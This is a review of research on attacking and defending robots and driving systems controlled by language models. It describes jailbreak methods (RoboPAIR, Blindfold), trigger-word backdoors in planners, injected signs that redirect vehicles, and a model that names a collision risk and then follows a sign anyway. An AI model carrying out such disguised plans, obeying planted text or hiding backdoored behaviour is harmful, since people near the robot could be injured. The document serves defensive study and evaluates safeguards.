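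Frequent updates keep the map more current but can create another weakness. If cars update the map from their own cameras, a pattern that hides a sign from a whole fleet for weeks could make it seem that the sign has been removed. A mapmaker can guard against this by adding signs quickly but deleting them only after a person or an independent record confirms the removal. Cars will then sometimes stop for signs that are still on the map but no longer exist.

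## From 2024: robots that take instructions through language models

A robot that takes orders through a language model can correctly understand a harmful order and carry it out. A map can correct a car that misreads a sign, but it can't prevent this failure. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 researchers began to test whether that training would also keep a robot from acting on them.

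### From a request to a movement

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the control of these robots as a loop. The language model plans a series of actions, conventional software carries one out, and the robot's sensors send the result back to the model, which can then revise its plan.

The system prompt, a text that the model receives before any request, lists the functions available to it. This list also limits the attacker, because a jailbreak of a robot has to produce a plan that the robot can execute, while a jailbreak of a chatbot only has to produce forbidden text. The plan can use only existing functions, in an order that works in the actual room. For example, a one-armed robot can't pick up a cup while it is holding something else. Jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the plans contain logical errors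 or invented functions.

Whether a command is harmful also depends on the robot's surroundings. Unlike instructions for building a bomb, which are harmful wherever they appear, "move forward" is harmful only if there is a person or a drop ahead.

### The first jailbroken robots

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues adapted an automatic attack on chatbots in which one language model keeps rewording a request while another scores the target's answers. Their version, RoboPAIR, also checks whether the robot could execute the answer.

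The researchers tested three systems. The first was Dolphins, an open driving model from Nvidia that takes a short video and answers in text. They had full access to it. The second was the Jackal, a wheeled robot whose planner used GPT-4o. They knew how the planner worked but couldn't alter the software below it. The third was Unitree's four-legged Go2, which used GPT-3.5. They could reach it only by voice.

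The researchers tested seven harmful tasks on each system, trying each task five times with each method. The tasks for the two robots included entering a keep-out zone, blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. The table gives the number of successes in 35 attempts.

| System | Plain request | Repeated with fewer details | Chatbot attack | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
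| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

An attack on the Go2 counted as a success only if the robot physically performed the action. No car moved in the Dolphins tests, where an attack succeeded if Dolphins wrote a plan that would be dangerous for a car to follow.

Without a jailbreak, Dolphins refused six of its seven tasks but wrote a plan for the seventh, accelerating through a stop sign, in all five attempts.

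Getting the robots to comply hardly took a sophisticated attack. When Robey and colleagues repeated a refused request with fewer details about its purpose, they succeeded in 101 of 105 attempts. They concluded that robots of this kind are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

The researchers also found that the Go2's model could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into anything in its path. A safety function that the model can switch off gives no protection if the model is jailbroken, which is another reason to put such functions on separate hardware. They informed Nvidia, Unitree and Clearpath, the Jackal's maker, before publishing.

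*BadRobot* (2024), released three months before RoboPAIR, also found that ordinary chatbot jailbreaks rarely made a robot move. It introduced 277 harmful requests, in categories ranging from physical harm to fraud, and three kinds of attack. One puts the request in a fictional context. Another exploits models that refuse in words, which would be enough to make a chatbot safe, but still output the commands for the harmful action. The third describes the harmful act in innocent terms.

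*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested both studies' attacks in a household simulator, with GPT-4o as the planner and 300 unsafe instructions. The three BadRobot attacks caused the intended harm in 32% to 55% of cases, and RoboPAIR did so in 50%. These rates are well below RoboPAIR's original 100%, partly because the simulated robot often failed even at safe tasks, completing only 65% of them. Some of its apparent resistance to the attacks was therefore just inability to carry out the instructions, which would disappear with a more capable planner.

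### Harmless steps in a harmful order

A plan can be dangerous even if every step looks harmless. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. A check that examines one step at a time may miss the connection if many ordinary steps separate the bleach from the coffee.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, built an automated attack based on this principle. Their system, Blindfold, turns a harmful goal into a series of ordinary-looking actions and hides the most revealing action among harmless ones. It then checks that a robot could perform the whole series. The attacker can observe the room beforehand but gets only one attempt.

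The researchers tested Blindfold in a simulator on eight language models, using 187 harmful instructions. Each model had an added safeguard that checked both the request and the plan. For two of the models, the table shows the share of requests that got past these defenses, the share of those that led to the intended harm, and the product of the two.

| Model | Attack | Accepted | Harmful, of those accepted | Harmful, of all |
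|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain request | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Blindfold without hiding | 59.8% | 80.1% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Blindfold | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |
| Phi-4 | Plain request | 29.7% | 12.2% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | Blindfold without hiding | 61.0% | 49.2% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | Blindfold | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46% |

GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer of the disguised requests than Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, but it caused harm more often because it was better at carrying out plans.

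Huang, Yang and colleagues also gave 20 harmful instructions to a real robotic arm controlled by GPT-4o. It accepted 18 and carried out 12. A toy stood in for a person and water for a toxic liquid, but the text given to the model described them as real. The researchers supplied the objects' coordinates, so a robot relying on its own vision would probably have succeeded less often.

The arm's safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout. It didn't prevent actions such as clipping the toy's hair with the gripper, which an arm can do slowly and within its normal range. This supports the argument of Ma, Guo and colleagues that limits on movement can't rule out every dangerous result.

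### From one robot to a team

Robots that work together can coordinate by sending each other messages in ordinary language. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who could talk to only one robot in a team. The robots had to patrol a warehouse without leaving their zones, work in a hospital without filming private areas, or escort a robot carrying dangerous cargo.

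The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The robot in direct contact with the attacker triggered 38.5% of them, and messages passed on by other robots triggered the other 61.5%. In 10.3% of the events, the harmful message had passed between robots at least five times. In the fastest case, the attacker influenced the whole team after an average of three rounds.

A model's resistance to direct attacks did not predict how well a team of robots using it would resist. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, scored 100 out of 100 for security when the researchers tested a single robot. In a team on warehouse patrol, it scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the harm spread. That score gives extra weight to harm that has passed through several robots, so it doesn't mean that 62% of the team misbehaved. One likely reason is that robots have to act on their teammates' messages to do their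 jobs, and a harmful message looks much like a legitimate one.

The study also rates the attack as stealthy, with scores of up to 0.89. The score is the share of all messages that the robots sent to each other rather than received from the attacker, so it doesn't measure whether a human supervisor would notice the attack.

A check on each robot's actions would work no matter who sent the order. For instance, if every patrol robot had a fixed boundary in its navigation software, no message could make the robot cross it. Preventing misuse of the hospital robots' cameras is harder, because the robots need them for legitimate work.

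### Backdoors in the planner

A backdoor is part of what the model has learned, so unlike a jailbreak, it doesn't have to overcome the model's training each time. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into a robot's task planner in *MuTRAP*, a Binghamton University study accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference.

Many robots share a general language model on a central server. Each robot adds a small set of trained numbers, called a soft prompt, that adapts the model to a job such as kitchen work. The researchers put the backdoor in the soft prompt and left the central model unchanged, so inspecting that model would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker must supply the soft prompt's training data or have access to its training.

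The researchers tested seven models. When a request contained a trigger word, the planner wrote the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, at least 99% of its plans were free of harmful actions. In a household simulator, planners with the backdoor did slightly better on average at ordinary tasks than those without it, so a performance test would not reveal the backdoor. The attack also worked with 20 different triggers at once, the least reliable of which succeeded 98% of the time, so blocking one discovered trigger would leave the others in place.

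In a demonstration with a real arm on a wheeled base, the researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger in the request. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand.

The attacker in that study still has to get the trigger word into a request. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs no unusual words. The supplier of a customized robot controller hides an instruction in the controller's system prompt, and the instruction takes effect after the robot performs a particular sequence of actions. Testers are unlikely to find the sequence by chance, because even a robot with only ten possible actions has 100,000 possible sequences of five.

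*From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) tests a defense against backdoors. A second language model compares each command with the operator's instruction and blocks the command if the two don't match. This suits backdoors because they make the robot depart from the instruction. It would not stop a jailbreak in which the attacker is the operator, because the command would then match the instruction.

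### What a text filter cannot see

A filter that checks only the incoming request can catch a plainly harmful order, but it can't detect whether someone is standing in front of the robot, what the robot put in a cup during an earlier step, or whether it has just completed a sequence that triggers a backdoor. It also misses text that the robot reads in its surroundings. A better safeguard has to check the robot's plan together with the state of the room.

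PROTEA, developed by several of the researchers who built the Binghamton backdoor, does this with another language model. It first removes from the description of the room any objects the plan doesn't use. A judge model then examines each action in turn, along with the current state of the room and the actions so far. If it classifies the action as harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, the system updates the description to record the action's effect, such as the cup now containing bleach, and moves to the next action.

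To test it, Altaweel and colleagues inserted 91 harmful behaviors into 750 household plans, some with five or more harmless steps between the harmful ones. They did not use plans from their own backdoored planner.

PROTEA helped some judge models and hindered others. Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only 53% and 51% of harmful plans when they judged a whole plan at once, and substantially more when they judged it step by step. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% judging whole plans and 94.6% judging step by step, but the share of its alarms that were false rose from 7% to 31%. Models like Grok-3-mini raised alarms about a robot approaching a trash can or throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

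### Safety rules in temporal logic

Another approach is to write the safety rules in a form that a program can check exactly. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), by the five researchers who developed RoboPAIR, introduced a guard called RoboGuard that does this. RoboGuard expresses the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

RoboGuard starts with general safety rules in plain language. A language model applies them to the current scene and writes them as formulas. In a kitchen, for example, a rule might say that after opening the oven door, the robot must close it before switching the oven on:

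$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{open}\rightarrow(\neg\,\text{switch on}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{close})\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point in the plan", $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". The whole formula means that whenever the robot opens the door, it must not switch the oven on until it has closed the door.

A program converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one action at a time and updates its state. Here it has a state for "door closed" and one for "door open". The plan "open, put in the dish, close, switch on" passes, but "open, put in the dish, switch on" fails at the third action because the automaton is still in the "door open" state. A plan that ends with the door open also fails, since $\mathbf{U}$ requires the robot to close it eventually. When a plan breaks a rule, RoboGuard requests a new one.

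The automaton applies the formula correctly however the attacker words the request, but a language model writes the formula and can get it wrong. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on an instruction that would leave an oven running with its door open. The language model wrote a rule against switching the oven off. The dangerous plan never switched the oven off, so RoboGuard approved it. In another test, the model prohibited switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it. Every time RoboGuard approved a harmful plan in these tests, the cause was an incorrect formula.

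### Refusing only the harmful part

Many guards can only accept or reject a whole request. If someone asks a robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open, rejecting the request also stops the robot from moving the mitt, which is harmless. Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph to keep the safe part of a request and drop the rest.

RuleGraph first turns six general principles, such as keeping exits clear, into rules about the objects in the room. It then splits the request into parts and checks whether each part is safe in the context of the whole request, because parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together. The safe parts become the robot's goal.

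The system then writes a separate plan toward that goal for each relevant rule, and a judge model checks each plan against its rule. RuleGraph combines the plans in pairs, and each combined plan has to satisfy the rules of both. With $n$ rules, this takes at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds, so eight rules take at most three. The judge never receives the planner's justification for a plan, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

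Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard and with SafePlan, which screens the request and then checks the plan against conditions written for it. They ran one test with 70 purely harmful requests, then repeated it with an informed attacker, who could observe each guard's internal decisions. Another test used 97 longer requests, most of which mixed safe and harmful parts. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful plan. Its last column shows the share of longer requests that the system handled entirely correctly.

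| Guard | Harmful requests | Informed attacker | Longer requests | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | not tested | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

The last column favors RuleGraph, because the other two were not designed to separate the parts of a request. Splitting the request seems to matter more than using the graph. When the researchers replaced the graph with a single plan checked against all the rules at once, the system still handled 67% of the longer requests correctly and let through only two harmful plans.

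RuleGraph also completed all 40 of the purely safe requests in a separate test. None of the 70 attempted attacks succeeded, which is encouraging, but a true success rate of about 4% could still produce the same result. The tests used symbolic descriptions of rooms, without a physical robot.

### Limits on the motion itself

A control barrier function works below the planner and limits how the robot moves. It defines a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and it requires

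$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a constant the designer chooses. As the robot gets closer to the edge, the maximum speed at which it is allowed to approach the edge falls.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a person who is standing still. At a distance of $x$ meters, $h=x-1$. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $h$ shrinks at that speed, so the rule becomes

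$$v\le\alpha(x-1)$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the limit is 2 m/s at a distance of 3 m, 1 m/s at 2 m and zero at 1 m. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s, the robot follows the command until it is 2.5 m from the person and then slows gradually. This requires braking at up to 1.5 m/s², so a robot with weaker brakes would need a smaller $\alpha$. If the person walks toward the robot, their speed must be subtracted from the limit.

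Taheri and colleagues describe a 2025 system, VLSA, that uses this method to keep a robot arm from hitting objects. It represents the arm's hand and each obstacle as an ellipsoid and corrects the planned motion only when a collision is imminent.

The limit works the same way whether the dangerous order comes from a jailbreak, a backdoor or a mistake. But it depends on sensors to locate the person, and it runs as software that an intruder might change. Like a hardware safety function, it protects only against the dangers it measures.

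### What guards cost in ordinary use

In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared six guards under identical conditions against the three BadRobot attacks, RoboPAIR and one other automated attack. They also gave the simulated robot 300 safe tasks to measure how often each guard interfered with them.

The table shows results for four of the guards. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained classifiers, used here to check the text of the finished plan. The other two check each action, AgentSpec with fixed rules and RoboSafe with a language model.

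| Guard | Attacks missed | Harm done | Safe requests blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 47.7% | none | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intervened almost as often in safe tasks (about 91%) as in attacks (about 93%). Llama Guard was much more selective when it checked the request before planning began, catching 60% of attacks and blocking only 2.7% of safe requests.

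As with false stop signs, even a low error rate matters when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, Llama Guard would block about 27 safe requests for each attack it faced, and the owner might want to switch it off.

The classifiers missed more attacks when they were also given a picture of the room, even though the picture should have helped them recognize dangers that the text doesn't mention. When Llama Guard checked the request, the share of attacks it missed rose from 40% to 54%. With pictures, the classifiers also blocked fewer safe requests, so they had become more lenient overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary household makes the request seem less suspicious.

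In the October study, RoboGuard missed 82% of attacks but still cut harm from 47.7% to 23.9%, which the researchers attribute to its replanning. In the tests by Taheri and colleagues, only 5.7% of harmful requests got a harmful plan past RoboGuard. Those tests used the robot functions and attacks from RoboGuard's own benchmark, whereas the October study used a wide range of household dangers. A guard's results on its own benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

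Speed also differed greatly. AgentSpec's rules took almost no time and the classifiers took less than a second per task, but RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds and RoboSafe 22.8. A delay of several seconds is tolerable before a robot starts to tidy a room, but a check that slow would be useless for stopping a robot already moving toward someone.

### Better-trained models or separate checks

Training has made models better at refusing plainly worded harmful requests. In 2024, the Jackal and the Go2 obeyed only 4 of 70 such requests. But a small change of wording defeated this protection. GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score, yet harm still spread through a team.

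Separate checks have worked better in tests so far. In the comparison by Taheri and colleagues, GPT-4o alone produced a harmful plan for 98.6% of the harmful requests. When a second copy of GPT-4o judged each plan and sent it back for revision, the figure fell to 4.3%, about as low as with RoboGuard or SafePlan. Much of the benefit therefore came from reviewing the plan at all, even with the same model. Judging a plan is easier than producing one because the judge can focus on whether the plan is dangerous.

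This comparison may understate how much training helps, because the robots and simulators mostly used models that were old by late 2026. Better training could also improve the checks, since most of them are language models, but a newer model doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite throughout, the share of harmful plans rose from 5.7% to 10% with RoboGuard and from 2.9% to 7.1% with SafePlan.

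Fixed rules and barrier functions don't depend on a language model's judgment while the robot is running, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to specify. They suit dangers that are the same in every room, such as hitting a person or leaving a permitted area. For dangers that depend on context, such as what is in a cup, a robot still needs a check that can interpret the situation, and that check will sometimes be wrong.

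## From 2025: written signs obeyed as commands, and attacks on models that output motion

A robot can also pick up a harmful instruction from its surroundings. If a driving model can read an unfamiliar detour notice and change its route, a sentence a stranger taped to a post can change its route too. Both reach the model as letters in a camera image, and nothing in the image proves who put them there.

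Models that combine pictures and language have long been sensitive to words written in images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces this sensitivity to CLIP, an early model that matches images with descriptions. Researchers found that CLIP classified objects with handwritten labels as whatever the labels said. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

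An attack that uses a written sentence relies on the ability to read, which many models share, and writing the sentence takes no knowledge of machine learning. A sticker's pattern, by contrast, often fails on a model it wasn't designed for. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how well pixel patterns transfer between image-editing programs directed by vision-language models in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. Faint patterns optimized on Qwen2.5-VL made it adopt the attacker's plan in up to 94% of cases, but they succeeded in at most 1.3% with GPT-4o.

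### CHAI: one sign for many views

Models follow only some of the signs they read, so *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searches for effective ones. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software and doesn't know the model's internal workings, but does know the vehicle's task and the model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need such tests.

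CHAI looks for the design $\pi$, meaning the sign's wording and colors, that succeeds in the largest number of pictures:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f\big(p,\,g(I_i,\pi)\big)=y_i^{*}\big]$$

$I_i$ is one of $n$ pictures of the scene, and $g$ inserts the sign into it. $f$ is the target model, $p$ is the text it receives along with the picture, and $y_i^{*}$ is the decision the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model makes that decision and 0 otherwise.

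There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so the search has two stages. Another language model proposes short phrases, learns which ones worked, and proposes more until it has a list of about ten. The program then chooses the phrase and the colors together. It samples designs at random, keeps the most successful, and makes similar designs more likely in the next round. The search needs only the target model's answers, not its gradients.

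Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a small open model, on three tasks using pictures. In the first, a drone had to choose an empty rooftop for an emergency landing, and the attacker's sign was on a crowded rooftop. In the second, a drone had to find a police car, and the sign was on a civilian car. The third used street scenes from six cameras on a car, and the attacker wanted an unsafe maneuver, such as driving on while pedestrians crossed.

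They also printed signs for a small robotic car. A second robotic car blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop. They put a sign telling the first car to go ahead either on the second car or beside it. The table gives the share of pictures in which the model made the attacker's chosen decision.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
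| Rooftop landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Street driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

For the rooftop, police-car and street tasks, these results come from pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs. GPT-4o's rate for street driving was almost the same, 81.8%, on the pictures they had used. The signs worked on new pictures because they were designed for many pictures at once, as the stickers of 2017 were. Signs designed for a single rooftop picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% of the time on new ones.

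The signs affected InternVL less, adding only 18 percentage points to its error rate in the street scenes. But it was also less safe without them. It selected driving at the obstacle in about one photograph in six that had no sign.

The wording mattered more than the colors, but the best results needed both. In the rooftop task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6% of the time even with optimized colors. Phrases from CHAI's list in plain colors succeeded 26% of the time, and searching over both wording and colors raised the rate to 73%.

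The robotic-car figures are model-level rates, based on answers to photographs rather than collisions in driving tests. The rooftop task also had a system-level test in a flight simulator, where the drone was moving and the view and lighting changed. The drone landed on the safe roof in every run without a sign, but on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with one.

For comparison, Burbano and colleagues tried an ordinary adversarial patch on a third model, LLaVA, in the rooftop task. A patch covering most of the roof succeeded 10% of the time. One covering 64% of the whole picture succeeded 40% of the time, but nobody could deploy a patch that large.

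Although people can easily read the signs, they may not report them. In some of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o also obeyed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which many passers-by wouldn't understand. An attacker can also show the text on a removable display and delete it afterwards.

### A collision risk named and ignored

In one robotic-car example, GPT-4o detected the vehicle ahead, read the sign on it and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then chose to go forward because the sign suggested this was safe.

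A better detector wouldn't have helped, because the model had already detected the obstacle. The explanation it generated suggests that it treated the sign as evidence about safety, rather than simply as an order, and gave the sign more weight than the obstacle. Signs often carry information that a driver lacks, such as that a bridge is closed around the next bend, but they can't make it safe to drive into a visible obstacle.

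A model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision. The rates with and without the sign are better evidence that the sign caused the error, because they don't depend on what the model wrote. But the explanation does show that a monitor would fail if it only checked whether the model mentioned the danger.

The researchers found the same pattern in a street scene with a real stop sign. GPT-4o recommended stopping at first, then recommended turning left after they added their own sign nearby. This was a single example, but the attack did not require the model to miss or misread the stop sign.

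A separate system that brakes for obstacles would prevent the robotic car's collision regardless of the model's output. It wouldn't prevent the left turn if the road were clear, because the danger there comes from ignoring the stop sign.

### Plain notes and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and both models that Burbano and colleagues tested are old by late 2026. Tests on somewhat newer models have given mixed results.

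Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into colored baskets. Three models planned the arm's next move from photographs of the table, but the arm didn't carry it out. The researchers composed 20 notes by hand and didn't optimize them for any model. A harmless greeting in the same place never caused an error.

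Almost every plan that followed a note also mentioned it in the model's explanation. The success rate is therefore roughly the chance that the model mentions the note, multiplied by the chance that it then obeys:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it if mentioned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

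Gemini mentioned more of the notes than GPT-4o did but obeyed a smaller share of those it mentioned, so the two were about equally vulnerable. Qwen did better on both measures.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes written as messages from an operator, the system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's real command. A more detailed command could make the attack more likely to succeed. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated a rule, perhaps because there was then a rule to replace.

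Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside GPT-4o. They used both helpful and misleading text, because a model that ignores all writing would look perfectly secure if tested only on malicious signs. In an image-editing task, GPT-5 ignored nearly all the text, following none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful text, although it could read both. Gemini followed 5.5% of the misleading text and 45.3% of the helpful text.

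These models also predate the leading ones of late 2026. The results don't show steady improvement with each generation. GPT-5's resistance would do more harm than good in a car, because a car has to notice road closures.

### Why filtering out text is no answer

The simplest defense is to find all the writing in an image and cover it before the model receives the image. Samarakoon and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that sorted fruit, and none of 5,400 attacks succeeded. The arm didn't need to read anything to sort fruit, so covering the writing didn't make it worse at the task.

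A filter that removes written instructions would also keep a car from reading stop signs, road closures and the boards that road crews hold up. Chang and colleagues measured the loss of useful instructions in their image-editing task. A filter that treated all embedded instructions as attacks reduced the success of both misleading and helpful text to zero.

A car could keep a separate recognizer for standard road signs and hide all other writing from the language model. It would still recognize ordinary stop signs, but it would miss improvised notices, which are among the unusual cases that developers hope language models can handle. A convincing copy of a standard sign would also fool the car, though it would fool human drivers too.

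Telling the model to ignore text in the scene takes less work than filtering but is less reliable. Samarakoon and colleagues found that this warning cut attack success from 29.4% to 0.3% for Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Two of the notes still worked every time on GPT-4o when the operator's command stated the sorting rule. A second call to the same model, asking whether the plan matched the command, reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 4.1%. Both defenses assume that the operator's command is always right, but a driver's command to go straight is wrong if the road ahead is closed.

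### Checking who wrote the sign

Another proposal is to accept instructions only from trusted sources. Burbano and colleagues argue that this can work in a closed setting, such as a home where a device obeys only the people who live there. On a public street, a car may need to respond to a police officer, a road worker or a bystander warning of an accident, and it can't have a list of them all.

Road authorities could publish a digitally signed record of temporary signs, so that cars could check a printed notice against it. This would help with planned roadworks. But in an emergency, the sign may go up before anyone updates the record, and a car that ignored every unconfirmed sign would then ignore a real warning.

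The car could instead obey any sign that tells it to stop or keep out, whoever wrote it, but never let writing override a hazard that its sensors detect or a stop sign that it has already recognized. The sign attack on the robotic car would fail under this rule. Attackers could still stop the car needlessly or send it down a wrong but open road, because the rule doesn't establish who wrote the sign.

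### Separating reading from commanding

Chang and colleagues divided the work into three steps, each a separate call to a vision-language model. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares that list with the user's instruction and classifies the text as either a legitimate warning or an attempt to take over the task. The third makes a plan that follows the warning if it was classified as legitimate, and the user's instruction otherwise.

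The table gives the share of misleading and helpful texts that five models followed in the image-editing task. "Reader only" means the model listed the text before planning but had no judge.

| Model | Misleading, no defense | Misleading, reader only | Misleading, full system | Helpful, no defense | Helpful, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
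| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 29.1% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Transcribing the text in a separate step was harmful for Gemini and Claude unless a judge followed. The transcribed words reach the planner as ordinary text, which these models are more likely to obey than words in a picture. The judge is therefore essential, but it is also a language model and receives the attacker's words in the same form.

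If the judge mistakenly accepts a sign as legitimate, the planner no longer receives the user's instruction and acts on the sign alone. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both the reader and the judge, which should be harder than fooling one model. That argument needs testing against attackers who design their signs for the whole system. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of text hidden in images, gives the same caution about its own tests of warnings and text extraction, because its attacks had targeted undefended models.

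The researchers also tried the system on a robot arm and on edited street pictures. Without it, the arm's GPT-4o planner ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. In the street pictures, the undefended model ignored a road-closed sign and obeyed an advertisement that pointed right. The full system handled all four cases correctly, but these demonstrations don't measure a success rate. Its three model calls in a row may also take too long for a moving car.

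### Training models to resist signs

Burbano and colleagues suggest training models to resist commands in images, for example by discouraging them from recognizing text there, but leave this for future work. Discouraging models from reading any text in images would have the same drawback as a filter. Training on examples of good and bad signs is more promising, but a sign's words alone don't determine whether it is good or bad. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three signs that all tell the car to turn right. One leads it around a roadblock, one has nothing to do with its route, and one sends it off a cliff.

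The training examples would therefore have to vary the surroundings as well as the words, and reward the model for obeying useful signs. Rewarding only refusals could produce a model that, like GPT-5 in the editing task, reads signs but almost never acts on them.

### Models that output motion

The attacks described so far make a model produce a decision in words, which other software then carries out. A vision-language-action model outputs the motion itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three usual parts: an image encoder that turns camera pictures into numbers, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into movements. Many such models output a short series of future movements at once.

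A safety program can check a written plan to open an oven before the robot acts, but when a model outputs joint positions instead, the program has no description of what the movement is for. The survey by Li and colleagues covers attacks with adversarial patches, harmful instructions, and inputs that make a robot freeze.

### Garbled instructions and the Alpamayo models

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia. The model receives camera images and a short text, writes out its reasoning, and outputs a path for the car. The attack garbles the text by changing capital letters, scrambling words and adding wrong characters, while keeping the intended meaning. Such errors could come from faulty speech recognition or text processing in a car. The attack doesn't alter the images or involve road signs.

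They ran 50 recorded scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator in which each movement changes what the car sees next. At every step, the model received a new random garbling, with no search for an especially harmful one. To separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors, they measured the extra deviation

$$\Delta_t=d(x'_t,x^{*}_t)-d(x_t,x^{*}_t)$$

Here $x^{*}_t$ is the reference position at time $t$, $x_t$ is the car's position with clean text, $x'_t$ is its position with garbled text, and $d$ is the distance between two positions. The attack succeeded if the average of $\Delta_t$ over some continuous stretch of time exceeded a threshold.

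By this measure, the attack succeeded in 36 of 50 scenes (72%) with Alpamayo 1 and 24 of 50 (48%) with Alpamayo 1.5. A successful attack made the car stray from its path but did not necessarily make it crash. With Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added only about three or four collisions.

Alpamayo 1 learned from examples, while version 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The additional training may explain why version 1.5 was harder to divert, though it was still vulnerable in almost half the scenes. Version 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

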